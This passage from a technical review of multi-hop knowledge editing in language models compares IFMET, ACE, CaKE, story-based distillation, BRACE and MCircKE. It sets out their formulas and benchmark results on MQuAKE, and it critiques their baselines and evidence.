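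The WISE results are weaker evidence. WISE may do better on the second hop because its edit comes in time, or because repeating the written object is enough. The formula also doesn't explain why WISE gets half of the first-hop edits right in Llama-3 when a late edit should usually miss, or why ROME gets so few right when an early edit should work. AlphaEdit does much better than ROME on those questions, although the test sets differ. An edit may need to reach the right layer, but that clearly isn't enough for the second step to succeed.

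Zhang and colleagues also counted how often models still gave the old answer after editing. When the edits came at the end of the chain, PMET's changes to early layers barely reduced GPT-J's rate, from 44.3% to 41.9%. When the edits began at the first hop, the rate fell from 38.4% to 23.6%.

### Where the model looks up the last fact

Zhang and colleagues propose IFMET, which adds a second edit in deeper layers. They first studied where GPT-J looks up the same fact in one-hop and two-hop questions. They call the bridge in a two-hop question the "implicit subject" because it is the subject of the second fact but the text never names it.

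Zhang and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer to see which words score highest there. In two-hop questions, the bridge signal peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer signal at layers 21 to 24. In one-hop questions, the subject signal had no clear peak before the answer signal began to rise. The researchers rescaled each signal to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, so the curves show the order of the signals but not how strong the bridge signal is.

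To test whether the bridge affects the answer, they then altered the last token's hidden state one layer at a time, making the bridge's name as unlikely as possible while changing other words' scores as little as possible. Doing this at layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer. Suppressing an unrelated word had no noticeable effect.

A similar test on the MLP outputs showed an effect at layers 17 to 21, and Zhang and colleagues found a comparable pattern in Llama 2 7B. They conclude that the model uses the bridge to retrieve the answer from these deeper MLP layers. But this test, as they describe it, changes the output of an MLP layer and then reads the answer from that same output. Changing the layer's input would better test whether the layer uses the bridge to retrieve the answer.

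If this explanation is right, the model can retrieve the capital of Spain in two places. Shallow MLP layers retrieve it at the word "Spain" when the question names the country, while deeper MLP layers retrieve it at the last token when the model has to infer the country. A shallow edit leaves the deeper copy unchanged, so the model still answers Madrid when it has to infer Spain.

### How IFMET edits both places

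IFMET needs a two-hop prompt that ends in the edited fact. For the Spain edit, it combines the edited fact with another whose object is Spain, such as Barcelona being in Spain. This gives the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", with Hartford as the target answer. Zhang and colleagues took these extra facts from Wikidata, kept those the model could already recall, and used up to three per relation for each edit.

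The edit then has two stages:

1. With the ordinary prompt, "The capital of Spain is", IFMET edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, using the keys at the subject's last token.
2. With the two-hop prompts, it edits layers 16 to 20, using the keys at the last token of the prompt.

Both stages use PMET. For each prompt, gradient descent finds a value that makes the model produce the new object. PMET then calculates a change Δ to the down-projection W that maps the prompt's key to this value while disturbing other outputs as little as possible:

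Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of the edits and V their new values, so V − WK is the difference between the new values and the current outputs. C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, scaled by a factor that sets how strongly to protect them. The larger C is along a direction, the less the edit changes the outputs for keys in that direction.

In the terms of Yao and colleagues, the second stage adds another gated term. Its key comes from a point where the model has already inferred Spain, so its gate can open even when the question never names Spain. The edit can carry over from Barcelona to Picasso only if the last token represents Spain and the request for its capital similarly in both cases.

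### What the deeper edit adds

Zhang and colleagues tested IFMET on the 3,000-case sample of MQuAKE. The table gives the percentage of new answers when the model does not write out its reasoning.

| Where the edits fall in the chain | Cases | Unedited GPT-J | PMET | IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,824 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| In the middle only | 390 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| At the end | 786 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 33.4 |
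| All cases | 3,000 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 23.0 |

The biggest gain is on edits at the end of the chain, as the theory predicts. PMET leaves the model no better on these than before editing, while IFMET raises accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4%. But the model can answer these questions correctly by repeating the object written by the edit, and IFMET's second stage trains it to produce that object at the end of a two-hop prompt. The gain therefore shows that the deeper edit affects the output, but not that the model worked out the bridge entity first.

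Without written reasoning, IFMET doesn't help with edits that fall only in the middle of a chain. These cases require the model to retrieve the new fact from a bridge and then use the result in another step, which the two-hop prompts don't cover. With written reasoning, IFMET reaches 19.5% on these cases, against 14.3% for PMET. Over the whole sample, written reasoning raises PMET to 17.0% and IFMET to 31.0%.

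Another reason for caution is that some test questions may be very close to the prompts used for the edit. The extra facts use the same relations as MQuAKE, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe removing the first hop of the test question from them. When Llama 2 supplied the extra facts instead of Wikidata, accuracy on a smaller subset was 26.9%, compared with 28.4% for the Wikidata version and 16.4% for PMET. The method evidently doesn't need Wikidata, but this comparison doesn't rule out overlap between the test questions and the edit prompts.

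To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time on a subset of cases in GPT-J:

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct recall of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Full IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Second stage only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| One-hop prompts in the deeper layers | 17.7% | 100% |
| Two-hop prompts in the shallow layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |

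The multi-hop gain comes from combining deeper layers with two-hop prompts. Adding deeper layers hardly helps if the edit uses the one-hop prompt, and two-hop prompts don't help if the edit stays in the shallow layers. This supports the idea that an edit must match the representation present when the model needs the fact. The second stage alone gives most of the gain but makes direct recall worse, so the model seems to need the fact in two places. IFMET also changes more neighbouring facts than PMET, leaving 69.9% unchanged compared with 78.6%.

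Yao and colleagues compared IFMET with other methods on newer models, but had to re-implement it because its code wasn't public. Their version builds on MEMIT instead of PMET and places the second stage in layers 17 to 20 of Llama-3 and 15 to 18 of Qwen2.5. On CF-3k, it answered 23.2% of cases with Llama-3 and 25.7% with Qwen2.5, about twice as many as MEMIT but fewer than half as many as CaKE. On MQuAKE-T, it scored 46.1% with Llama-3, compared with 3.7% for MEMIT, and 52.8% with Qwen2.5, compared with 18.5%. Most edits in that dataset change who holds an office, and such facts probably tend to come last in the chain, where IFMET helps most.

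The re-implementation may not be representative of the method. In Llama-3, its score rose from 23.2% on CF-3k to 36.5% on CF-3k-v2, while no other method's score differed by more than about 3 points between the two versions. Its results should count as a rough check on the method rather than a precise ranking.

### ACE: choosing layers by tracing neurons

IFMET uses a fixed range of deeper layers for each model. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, choose the layers by measuring the contributions of individual neurons. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

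MLP output = Σ mₖvₖ, where mₖ = σ(uₖ·h)

The vector uₖ determines which hidden states h activate neuron k, σ is the nonlinear function, and vₖ is what the neuron adds to the hidden state when active. Yang and colleagues distinguish value neurons, which directly raise the probability of the answer, from query neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers.

To score a value neuron, they compare the probability of the answer with and without the neuron's contribution c = mₖvₖ:

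value score = log p(answer | h + c) − log p(answer | h)

A query neuron may not make the answer more likely by itself. They score it by the inner product of its contribution with the input vector uⱼ of a value neuron:

query score = c·uⱼ

A high score means that the query neuron pushes the hidden state in a direction that activates the value neuron. In their account, a bridge acts through query neurons, which activate the value neurons that hold the next fact. If an edit changes only the value neurons, the model may not activate them properly during a multi-hop question.

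Yang and colleagues tested this in GPT-J by removing the 100 top-scoring query neurons in layer 16 or layer 18. The model's performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. The number of active value neurons dropped from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18 and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while other value neurons changed little. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons drive later ones, but weaker evidence that they represent the bridge, because the researchers found mostly unrelated words when they translated query neurons into words, whereas some value neurons clearly corresponded to the answer.

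Another of their experiments shows how few neurons may be needed to write an answer. For the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", they removed 27 neurons associated with the correct word, and accuracy over 1,000 samples fell to 3.2%. Removing 27 other high-scoring neurons left accuracy at 59.4%. But the experiment used one single-hop prompt, so it doesn't test how the model combines facts.

### What ACE edits

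ACE scores individual neurons but selects whole layers to edit. It adds up the scores in each layer, ranks the layers, and applies PMET to the MLP down-projections of the top-ranked ones, editing the value layers first and the query layers second. Yang and colleagues got the rankings by running the model on all the multi-hop questions in their dataset, so the test questions probably influenced the choice of layers.

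The ACE paper gives two different lists of the layers chosen for GPT-J. Its analysis places the query layers at 16 to 18 and the value layers at 28 to 30, but its experimental settings list layers 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. The second list is more likely the one used, because GPT-J has only 28 layers and the paper describes ACE as editing nine layers in another experiment. For Qwen3-8B, the settings list 25 to 27 as query layers and 28 to 32 as value layers.

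This affects what ACE can show about the circuit. Layers 3 to 8 are the ones IFMET edits in its first stage, not the ones where Yang and colleagues removed query neurons. Yang and colleagues' value layers are also well above layers 17 to 21, where Zhang and colleagues placed the deeper look-up. Both methods extend editing to deeper layers, but not to the same ones.

Yang and colleagues also leave unclear which prompts they use for the deeper edit. They say they use multi-hop prompts, but their algorithm generates only a one-hop prompt for each fact. In IFMET, the choice between the two made the difference between a large gain and almost none.

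### How well ACE works

Yang and colleagues tested ACE on cases that the unedited model almost always answered correctly. The prompts included worked examples with written reasoning, so the scores don't measure latent reasoning alone. The percentages below are for new answers after editing.

| Method | GPT-J, all cases | GPT-J, one edit | Qwen3-8B, all cases | Qwen3-8B, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
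| ROME | 35.0 | 44.5 | 28.8 | 35.1 |
| MEMIT | 38.6 | 64.3 | 18.7 | 29.8 |
| PMET | 37.0 | 49.3 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| ACE | 46.5 | 45.3 | 58.2 | 60.2 |

The paper's headline gains for ACE, 9.44 points on GPT-J and 37.46 on Qwen3-8B, are measured against PMET. The gains are about 8 and 29 points over the best competing method for each model. On GPT-J, ACE does worse than both MEMIT and PMET when a case has one edit, and its advantage comes from cases with two or more. On Qwen3-8B, ACE leads for every number of edits.

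Part of ACE's advantage over PMET may come from storing the edits more reliably. Qwen3-8B directly recalled 99.4% of edits made with ACE, but only 75.6% of those made with PMET. A model that hasn't learned the new fact can't combine it with another. Better recall can't explain the whole gap, though, because ACE leads to nearly three times as many correct multi-hop answers.

The number of edited layers doesn't seem to explain ACE's advantage either. When PMET edited as many layers as ACE, it reached only 38.3% on GPT-J and 21.1% on Qwen3-8B. But Yang and colleagues didn't compare ACE with IFMET, so their results can't show whether tracing neurons works better than choosing a sensible range of deeper layers.

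Yang and colleagues also left out some of the edits to see which layers mattered. Skipping the three highest-ranked query layers reduced accuracy by 16.5% on GPT-J and 22.3% on Qwen3-8B, relative to full ACE. Skipping the two highest-ranked value layers reduced it by 26.9% and 40.5%. Their introduction gives 16.51% for query layers and 40.45% for value layers, but the first figure comes from GPT-J and the second from Qwen3-8B, which makes the difference look larger than it is in either model. The results show that both groups of edits contribute, but not that they play different roles, since skipping other edited layers might have had a similar effect.

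### What the deeper edits leave unchanged

Both methods edit only MLP layers, so the attention heads that carry the bridge to the last token keep their old weights. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave these heads unchanged because they think attention stores general abilities that an edit shouldn't change. If the bridge never reaches the last token, as in the propagation failures that Yao and colleagues describe, nothing activates a new fact in the deeper layers.

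The deeper edits also don't directly address questions in which the first hop is edited. For the Mathews edit, IFMET's second stage would use a prompt that describes him indirectly and train the model to answer "United Kingdom". The model already knows that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, but to use that fact it has to represent the new country at the right place, early enough for the upper layers to look up the capital. Shi raises this objection to both methods, arguing that they change where the answer is written without changing what the bridge becomes.

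IFMET raises accuracy on edits at the start of the chain from 12.1% to 20.2%, but that group also includes cases where later hops were edited. Yang and colleagues group their results by the number of edits, not by their position. Neither team reports how well its own method works when only the first hop has changed, as in the question about Mathews's capital.

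## Can training on practice questions make the model use the new fact?

IFMET and ACE begin by choosing which layers to edit, whereas in CaKE, training determines which layers change. Yao and colleagues write practice questions that require the model to use the new fact at different points in its computation, then fine-tune the model on them with LoRA. They base the questions on their analysis of the circuit, but the training procedure doesn't measure the circuit or limit the change to it.

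### From one fact to a training set

CaKE starts with plain statements of the new fact. In the paper's main example, which changes a person's citizenship from Switzerland to Japan, the statements are "PersonX is a citizen of Japan" and several paraphrases. Yao and colleagues then add two kinds of practice task.

One kind of practice question makes the model retrieve the fact late in its computation. In the prompt, PersonX wears green, two other people wear red and blue, and the question is what citizenship the person in green has. The model first has to identify that person, and by then the early layers have run, so it should have to look up the citizenship in later ones. Yao and colleagues intend this to strengthen bridge signals that are too weak to trigger the next look-up. It should also help when the model needs the fact only after the edited early layers, which is where ROME fails.

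The other kind makes the model use the fact for a further step. For example, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page that mentions PersonX's country. This task targets weak signals and propagation failure, in which the bridge never reaches the last token. It also addresses the problem that late edits, such as WISE's, take effect after the model has used the old fact.

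For the edit that makes Eddie Mathews a British citizen, the same recipe would give a training set like this:

| Part of the training set | Prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Eddie Mathews is a citizen of | the United Kingdom |
| Paraphrase | The country that counts Eddie Mathews as a citizen is | the United Kingdom |
| Late retrieval | One man wears red, another wears blue and Eddie Mathews wears green. The man in green is a citizen of | the United Kingdom |
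| Further step | A book mentions the United Kingdom on page 6 and China on page 72. Which page mentions Eddie Mathews's country? | Page 6 |

The practice questions use invented attributes, such as clothes and page numbers, so that "London" never appears in them. If a question asked for the capital of Mathews's country and gave "London" as the answer, the model could memorize London as a fact about Mathews. A correct answer on the benchmark would then not show whether the model had combined two facts.

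Yao and colleagues write question templates for each type of fact. For a person's language, one template assigns speakers of different languages to teams at a global company and asks which team the person would join. For a person's field of work, another asks which section of a book to read to learn about that field. A separate language model, GLM-4-plus, uses the templates for the relevant type of fact to write three questions, filling in the other people, countries or fields at random.

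The model can solve these tasks by the route that Yao and colleagues want, but also by easier ones. The green-clothes prompt contains the name "Eddie Mathews", so early layers can retrieve the United Kingdom at the name and attention can copy it to the end of the prompt. This wouldn't work on a real last-hop-edit question, which never names the subject of the edited fact. In the page task, the United Kingdom is always the right country, so the model could find the page number next to "United Kingdom" without recalling anything about Mathews. According to Shi, CaKE's protocol trains a separate LoRA for each test case, so no examples about other people's citizenships discourage this shortcut.

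The page task also differs from the Mathews question because its second fact, the page number, is in the prompt, whereas the capital of the United Kingdom is stored in the model's weights. The paper's introduction does mention a prompt that requires a stored fact, in which Japan is coloured green and the model has to name the capital of the green country. But that prompt names Japan directly, so the model doesn't need the edited fact to answer.

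### What the training changes

CaKE minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss over its training set D:

L = average over (x, y) in D of [ −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, θ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the desired output, yₜ is its t-th token, and θ stands for the LoRA weights. Each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens of y, which the formula leaves out. A correct token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

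The loss depends only on the words the model produces. It is the usual loss for plain LoRA fine-tuning, so any advantage specific to CaKE has to come from the practice questions. Only tests on the trained model can show whether those questions build the intended circuit.

The LoRA matrices have rank 8 and a scaling setting of 32. In the standard form of LoRA, this changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + (32/8)·BA

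where A and B are the two thin matrices. Training uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of four examples. The paper lists 40, 50 and 60 passes over the data without saying which number goes with which model.

According to the main text of the paper's final version, which Yao and colleagues posted in November 2025, LoRA covers all layers. According to the appendix, it adds parameters to the feed-forward module. These descriptions are consistent if CaKE trains the feed-forward module in every layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Yao and colleagues chose all layers because they found it hard to determine the best one to edit.

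If the attention weights don't change, CaKE can only repair a propagation failure indirectly, by making the MLP layers write a bridge that the existing attention heads pick up. But Shi describes the official protocol as applying LoRA to the attention matrices as well, so CaKE's published scores and Shi's later tests may come from slightly different methods.

### How well CaKE scores

Yao and colleagues tested CaKE on the 3,000-case sample of MQuAKE-CF, the later version of that sample, and the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T. The table gives multi-hop accuracy in percent.

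| Method | Llama-3-8B: CF-3k | Llama-3-8B: CF-3k-v2 | Llama-3-8B: T | Qwen2.5-7B: CF-3k | Qwen2.5-7B: CF-3k-v2 | Qwen2.5-7B: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 27.0 | 28.6 | 5.3 | 40.7 | 39.5 | 15.6 |
| ROME | 17.6 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 10.1 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 17.2 |
| WISE | 24.0 | 21.0 | 62.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
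| IFMET | 23.2 | 36.5 | 46.1 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 52.8 |
| LoRA | 27.6 | 24.6 | 66.0 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 57.1 | 81.4 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 87.8 |

CaKE beats the best competing method by 15 to 37 points in every test. The comparison also included MeLLo, which stores the edits in a separate memory and prompts the model to break each question into parts. MeLLo reached 56.5% on MQuAKE-T with Qwen2.5 but no more than about 16% on either version of the CF sample, partly because the models had trouble following its prompt format.

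Yao and colleagues compared CaKE with only LoRA and MeLLo on Llama-3-70B-Instruct because their computing power was limited. CaKE scored 65.4% on CF-3k and LoRA scored 53.2%. On MQuAKE-T, CaKE scored 94.6% and LoRA scored 90.6%. Plain LoRA gains much more from the larger model than CaKE does, so CaKE's lead on CF-3k shrinks from about 30 points to 12.

The row for the unedited models presumably shows how often they gave the original answers. If so, Llama-3-8B edited with CaKE correctly answers questions about invented facts twice as often as the original model did for the same questions about real ones. Practice may have made it better at combining facts in general, or it may just repeat the new object more often. The green-clothes task trains it to do that when the question describes the person indirectly.

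Yao and colleagues also grouped Llama-3-8B's results on CF-3k-v2 by number of hops and position of the edit. CaKE improved accuracy for every number of hops and every position, and its advantage over other methods was especially large on four-hop questions. The practice tasks have only two hops, so a model that had merely learned their format should do worse as the chain gets longer. But a four-hop question can also end in an edited fact, so some of the advantage on long chains may again come from repetition.

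For direct evidence about the circuit, they returned to the question about Eddie Mathews's capital, which the CaKE model answered correctly with "London". They measured the scores (logits) that the hidden state at the last token gives to the bridge, the United Kingdom, and to the second relation, capital. Both scores were higher after CaKE than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and much higher for the bridge.

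One would see this if CaKE had repaired the route from the bridge to the last token, but also if training had simply made "United Kingdom" more likely, since it is the answer to most of the practice prompts. The model went on to "London", which favours the first explanation in this case, but this is a single question. A comparison with plain LoRA would be more informative than one with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, because LoRA also trains the model to say "United Kingdom", yet the model trained with it answered this question with "not known".

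### Is it the practice questions that help?

The most important comparison in the paper is between CaKE and LoRA, because both fine-tune the model but only CaKE uses practice questions. The paper says the LoRA baseline trains on the "raw knowledge", but not whether this includes the paraphrases. If it doesn't, CaKE differs from LoRA by training on several wordings of the fact, on more text, and on some text that requires reasoning. Any of these differences could raise its score.

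The single-fact scores suggest that the LoRA baseline also had a more basic problem. The table shows each method's hop-wise accuracy (labelled "single facts") next to its multi-hop accuracy.

| Model and test set | Single facts: LoRA | Single facts: CaKE | Multi-hop: LoRA | Multi-hop: CaKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CF-3k | 35.1 | 90.6 | 24.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, CF-3k | 66.0 | 90.6 | 27.6 | 57.3 |
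| Llama-3-8B, T | 92.3 | 91.5 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, CF-3k | 93.1 | 93.5 | 53.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, T | 90.1 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 94.6 |

In the first two rows, the model edited with LoRA often gets the individual facts wrong, so it has little chance of combining them. With Qwen2.5 it does much worse on single facts than the unedited model, which scored 73.4%, so something evidently went wrong in training that baseline. The last three rows are a better test of the practice questions because both methods do about equally well on single facts. CaKE still leads there, by 15, 12 and 4 points. These gaps are a fairer estimate of what CaKE's extra data adds than the gaps of 30 points or more in the first two rows, but they still combine the effects of the paraphrases and the practice questions.

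CaKE's lead on two-hop MQuAKE cases fell to between 4 and 7 points across three models when compared with Shi's plain LoRA, which does train on paraphrases. The two methods did about equally well on questions where the edited fact was the first hop.

Yao and colleagues also don't report results with one kind of practice task removed. If CaKE did as well without the page task, for instance, its gains would probably come from producing the new object in more varied contexts. If it did worse only on first-hop-edit questions, that would be good evidence that the page task teaches the model to carry the bridge into another step. The paper lists the link between a model's training data and the abilities it acquires as a topic for further research.

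### Questions built on a background story

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that CaKE lacks. Like CaKE, its method trains the model on questions that need the new fact, but it draws the rest of each question from what the model already knows instead of inventing it.

Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling, a fictional person, has become the CEO of McDonald's. Training proceeds in four steps:

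1. Another language model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story about the appointment, much like a news report. It gives the circumstances and connects the new fact to things the model knows.
2. The unedited model lists related facts, such as McDonald's slogan, and combines them with the new one into questions such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes any question that doesn't need the new fact.
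3. The unedited model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. In this role it is the teacher.
4. A copy of the model with a LoRA, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story. The story stays in the student's prompt about one time in ten.

The slogan question differs from CaKE's page task because its text doesn't include the slogan. The student has to identify McDonald's and then retrieve a stored fact about it. However, the slogan question uses the new fact backwards, going from the CEO to the company, whereas the Mathews question goes forwards from the man to his new country.

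The training loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D_KL( p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q) )

Here q is the question, c the story and r the response, while θ and θ′ are the weights of the teacher and the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the student without the story gives every possible next token the same probability as the teacher with it. This loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including plausible alternatives, whereas cross-entropy on a fixed answer rewards only the chosen token.

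Gao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, usually training one LoRA on all the edits in a dataset. A model trained this way can't succeed by giving the same object as the answer to every question. They used a filtered version of the 3,000-case MQuAKE sample, which left out questions the unedited model had answered wrongly, and ReCoE, which tests edited facts in tasks such as counting, sorting and comparing. They also built FictBio from MQuAKE-T, which covers realistic changes such as a new CEO or head of government. FictBio gives these positions to fictional people so that the model has no earlier knowledge of them.

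The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3 answered correctly without written reasoning. ICE, an earlier distillation method, trains on questions that ask for the edited fact directly. The last two rows use the same teacher and student set-up and differ only in their training questions.

| Method | FictBio | FictBio, two or three new facts | MQuAKE-CF | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 41.8 |
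| ICE | 68.7 | 29.2 | 18.0 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5 | 36.5 | 23.7 | 28.8 |
| Distillation, single-hop questions | 88.7 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 65.5 |
| Distillation, multi-hop questions | 93.8 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 78.9 |

On MQuAKE-CF, replacing single-hop practice questions with multi-hop ones raises accuracy from 36.0% to 89.0%. Better recall can't explain the gain, because the model recalls 99.8% of the edits when asked directly after single-hop training and 98.6% after multi-hop training. This is the strongest evidence so far that practice questions help a model use a fact it has already learned.

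The gain on FictBio is only about 5 points. Most of its questions probably end in the new fact, as those of MQuAKE-T seem to, so a model can answer them by giving the new person's name. That would also explain why ordinary fine-tuning does so well there and so badly on MQuAKE-CF. Questions that combine two or three new facts are harder to answer by repetition, and the multi-hop version leads by 9 points on these.

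It is harder to tell how much of the 89.0% comes from reasoning with the new fact. When the model writes its own practice questions from real facts, it may combine the same two facts as a test question does. The student could then answer from memory. Gao and colleagues' tests with reworded questions show that the method doesn't depend on exact phrasing, but the same pair of facts could still have appeared in training. CaKE avoids this problem by using invented attributes, but the model then doesn't practise looking up a stored second fact.

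When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher the bare fact instead of the stories, the student became worse at both recalling the edit and using it. The teacher's written reasoning shows a likely cause. The bare fact contradicted what the teacher had learned and came with no explanation, so the teacher sometimes wrote that the fact was wrong and that it would go along with it only because the user wanted it to. A student trained on such responses learns to treat the new fact as an assumption for one question rather than as true.

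Invented edits cause similar trouble when the student reasons in writing. The accuracy of a Qwen3 student trained only on final answers fell from 89.0% to 43.6% on MQuAKE-CF when it had to write out its steps. In one case it correctly recalled, in line with the edit, that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then called this fictional and went back to its old knowledge. Training on the teacher's full reasoning and answers raised accuracy to 83.0%. For the more plausible changes in FictBio, training on full reasoning lowered accuracy instead. With written reasoning, a student trained only on answers got 99.0% of the questions with several new facts right, while one trained on full reasoning got 58.3% because it sometimes copied irrelevant steps from the teacher.

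The benefit extends beyond Qwen3 to Llama 3.1, which scored 84.8% on MQuAKE-CF without written reasoning and 78.3% with it. With half as many practice questions, the results were still well above those of the other methods.

Shi tried a reduced version on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote about five multi-hop questions per edit and answered them with the new fact, rather than a story, in its prompt. On first-hop-edit questions, the edited models scored 34% to 38%, compared with 30% for LoRA with paraphrases. This gain is much smaller than Gao and colleagues found on MQuAKE-CF. Larger models, the stories and the choice of test questions could each account for part of the difference. Gao and colleagues don't report results for first-hop-edit questions separately, so how their full method would do on them is unclear.

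### Describing the bridge in the same words

*Anchoring the Bridge Across Hops* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRACE, which uses training data without practice questions. BRACE addresses a mismatch between how a model represents an entity as the object of a new fact and how it represents the same entity as the subject of an old one. Lin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in small models.

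The remedy is to describe the bridge in the same words in both places. According to Shi, BRACE keeps a shared pool of descriptions for the bridge and uses one whenever the bridge appears in the training text. If an edit makes someone an employee of Toyota, the training sentence would say that they work for "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". BRACE then adds facts that the model already knows about Toyota, using descriptions from the same pool. The shared words should make the two representations more similar, so that knowledge attached to one becomes available from the other.

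BRACE does not describe the final answer to a test question, and it removes any description or added fact that contains that answer. For example, if the question asked which country the employer comes from, the word "Japanese" would give the answer away. The model is therefore never trained on the second hop of the test question, though it is trained on other facts about the same bridge. In this respect BRACE falls between CaKE, which uses invented second facts, and the method of Gao and colleagues, which may train on the real ones.

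Shi tested BRACE as a competitor to LEGIBLE, Shi's own method. When allowed 64 tokens of output, as in BRACE's own protocol, models trained with BRACE scored 36% or 37% on first-hop-edit questions, again a little above LoRA with paraphrases. With the 10 tokens that Shi allowed the other methods, they scored only 24% to 26%, because they wrote a description before each name and ran out of space. Across all two-hop MQuAKE cases, even with 64 tokens, BRACE did worse than LoRA with paraphrases on Qwen2.5 (59% against 71%) and about the same on the other two models.

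Shi also checked whether the shared descriptions had changed how the models represent the bridge in the test questions. For each layer in which the second hop reads the bridge, Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the first-hop phrase with the unedited model's states for the old and the new entity. The state was closer to the new entity in 42% to 48% of these layers after BRACE and in 46% to 51% after LoRA with paraphrases, so the shared descriptions had not brought the bridge any closer to the new entity.

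## Can the circuit be mapped and the edit confined to it?

CaKE and BRACE let training determine which weights change. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCircKE (Mechanistic Circuit-based Knowledge Editing), which selects the weights before training. For each edit, it maps the components that the unedited model uses on a multi-hop question, then fine-tunes only those components on the new fact. The training text is a plain statement of the edit, without practice questions. If MCircKE beats ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, the choice of weights should be the reason.

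### Drawing the map

Zhao and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the MLP of each layer and four matrices from each attention head. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. A connection runs from one node to another if the output of the first reaches the input of the second through the residual stream.

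Each component adds to that running sum, so it connects to nearly every component above it, and the number of connections grows quickly with model size. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The same method gives about 811,000 for GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 20 heads and which Zhao and colleagues use for most of their analysis.

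The method finds the connections that matter by comparing two prompts. In one example, the original facts are that Fernando Santos is a citizen of Portugal and that Portugal's head of state is Marcelo de Sousa. The clean prompt combines them by asking for the current head of state of Santos's country of citizenship. ChatGPT then writes a corrupted prompt that differs only in naming Lionel Messi instead, which changes the answer to Javier Milei. Any difference between the two runs must come from the change of person. The prompts also have to line up piece by piece, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this whole family of techniques has the same requirement.

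When a model can't answer a question, the map shows which components respond to a different name, and these may not be the ones that would combine the two facts. The example may have this problem, since neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J can have learned that Milei is head of state. He took office in December 2023, years after both models were released. Zhao and colleagues don't say that they map only questions the model answers correctly.

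### Scoring the connections

The most direct way to score a connection is to patch it. The researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces what the connection carries with its value from the corrupted run, and measures how much the loss changes. For GPT-2 Large, that would take about 811,000 runs per edit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the changes together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

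EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

Here zᵤ is the output of component u on the clean prompt x, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇ᵥL is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to component v. The estimate therefore assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the clean and corrupted values.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a component outputs 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the probability of the right answer is the logistic (S-shaped) function of that output. Patching lowers the probability by about 0.50, from 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so EAP estimates a drop of only 0.015 and the connection looks unimportant.

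Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

φ(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

In this formula, x and x′ are the clean and corrupted prompts as sequences of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens. Because the prompts are in this form, the model can also run on a blend of the two. Hanna and colleagues use five points, as does MCircKE. In the logistic example, five points give an estimated drop of 0.35, which is still too low but high enough to keep the connection on the map.

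EAP-IG is a sensible choice for this job. Attribution methods like it were among the best performers in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts EAP-IG among the benchmark's two best attribution methods, but reports that replacing its gradients with another rule, RelP, gave the best score on three of five tasks.

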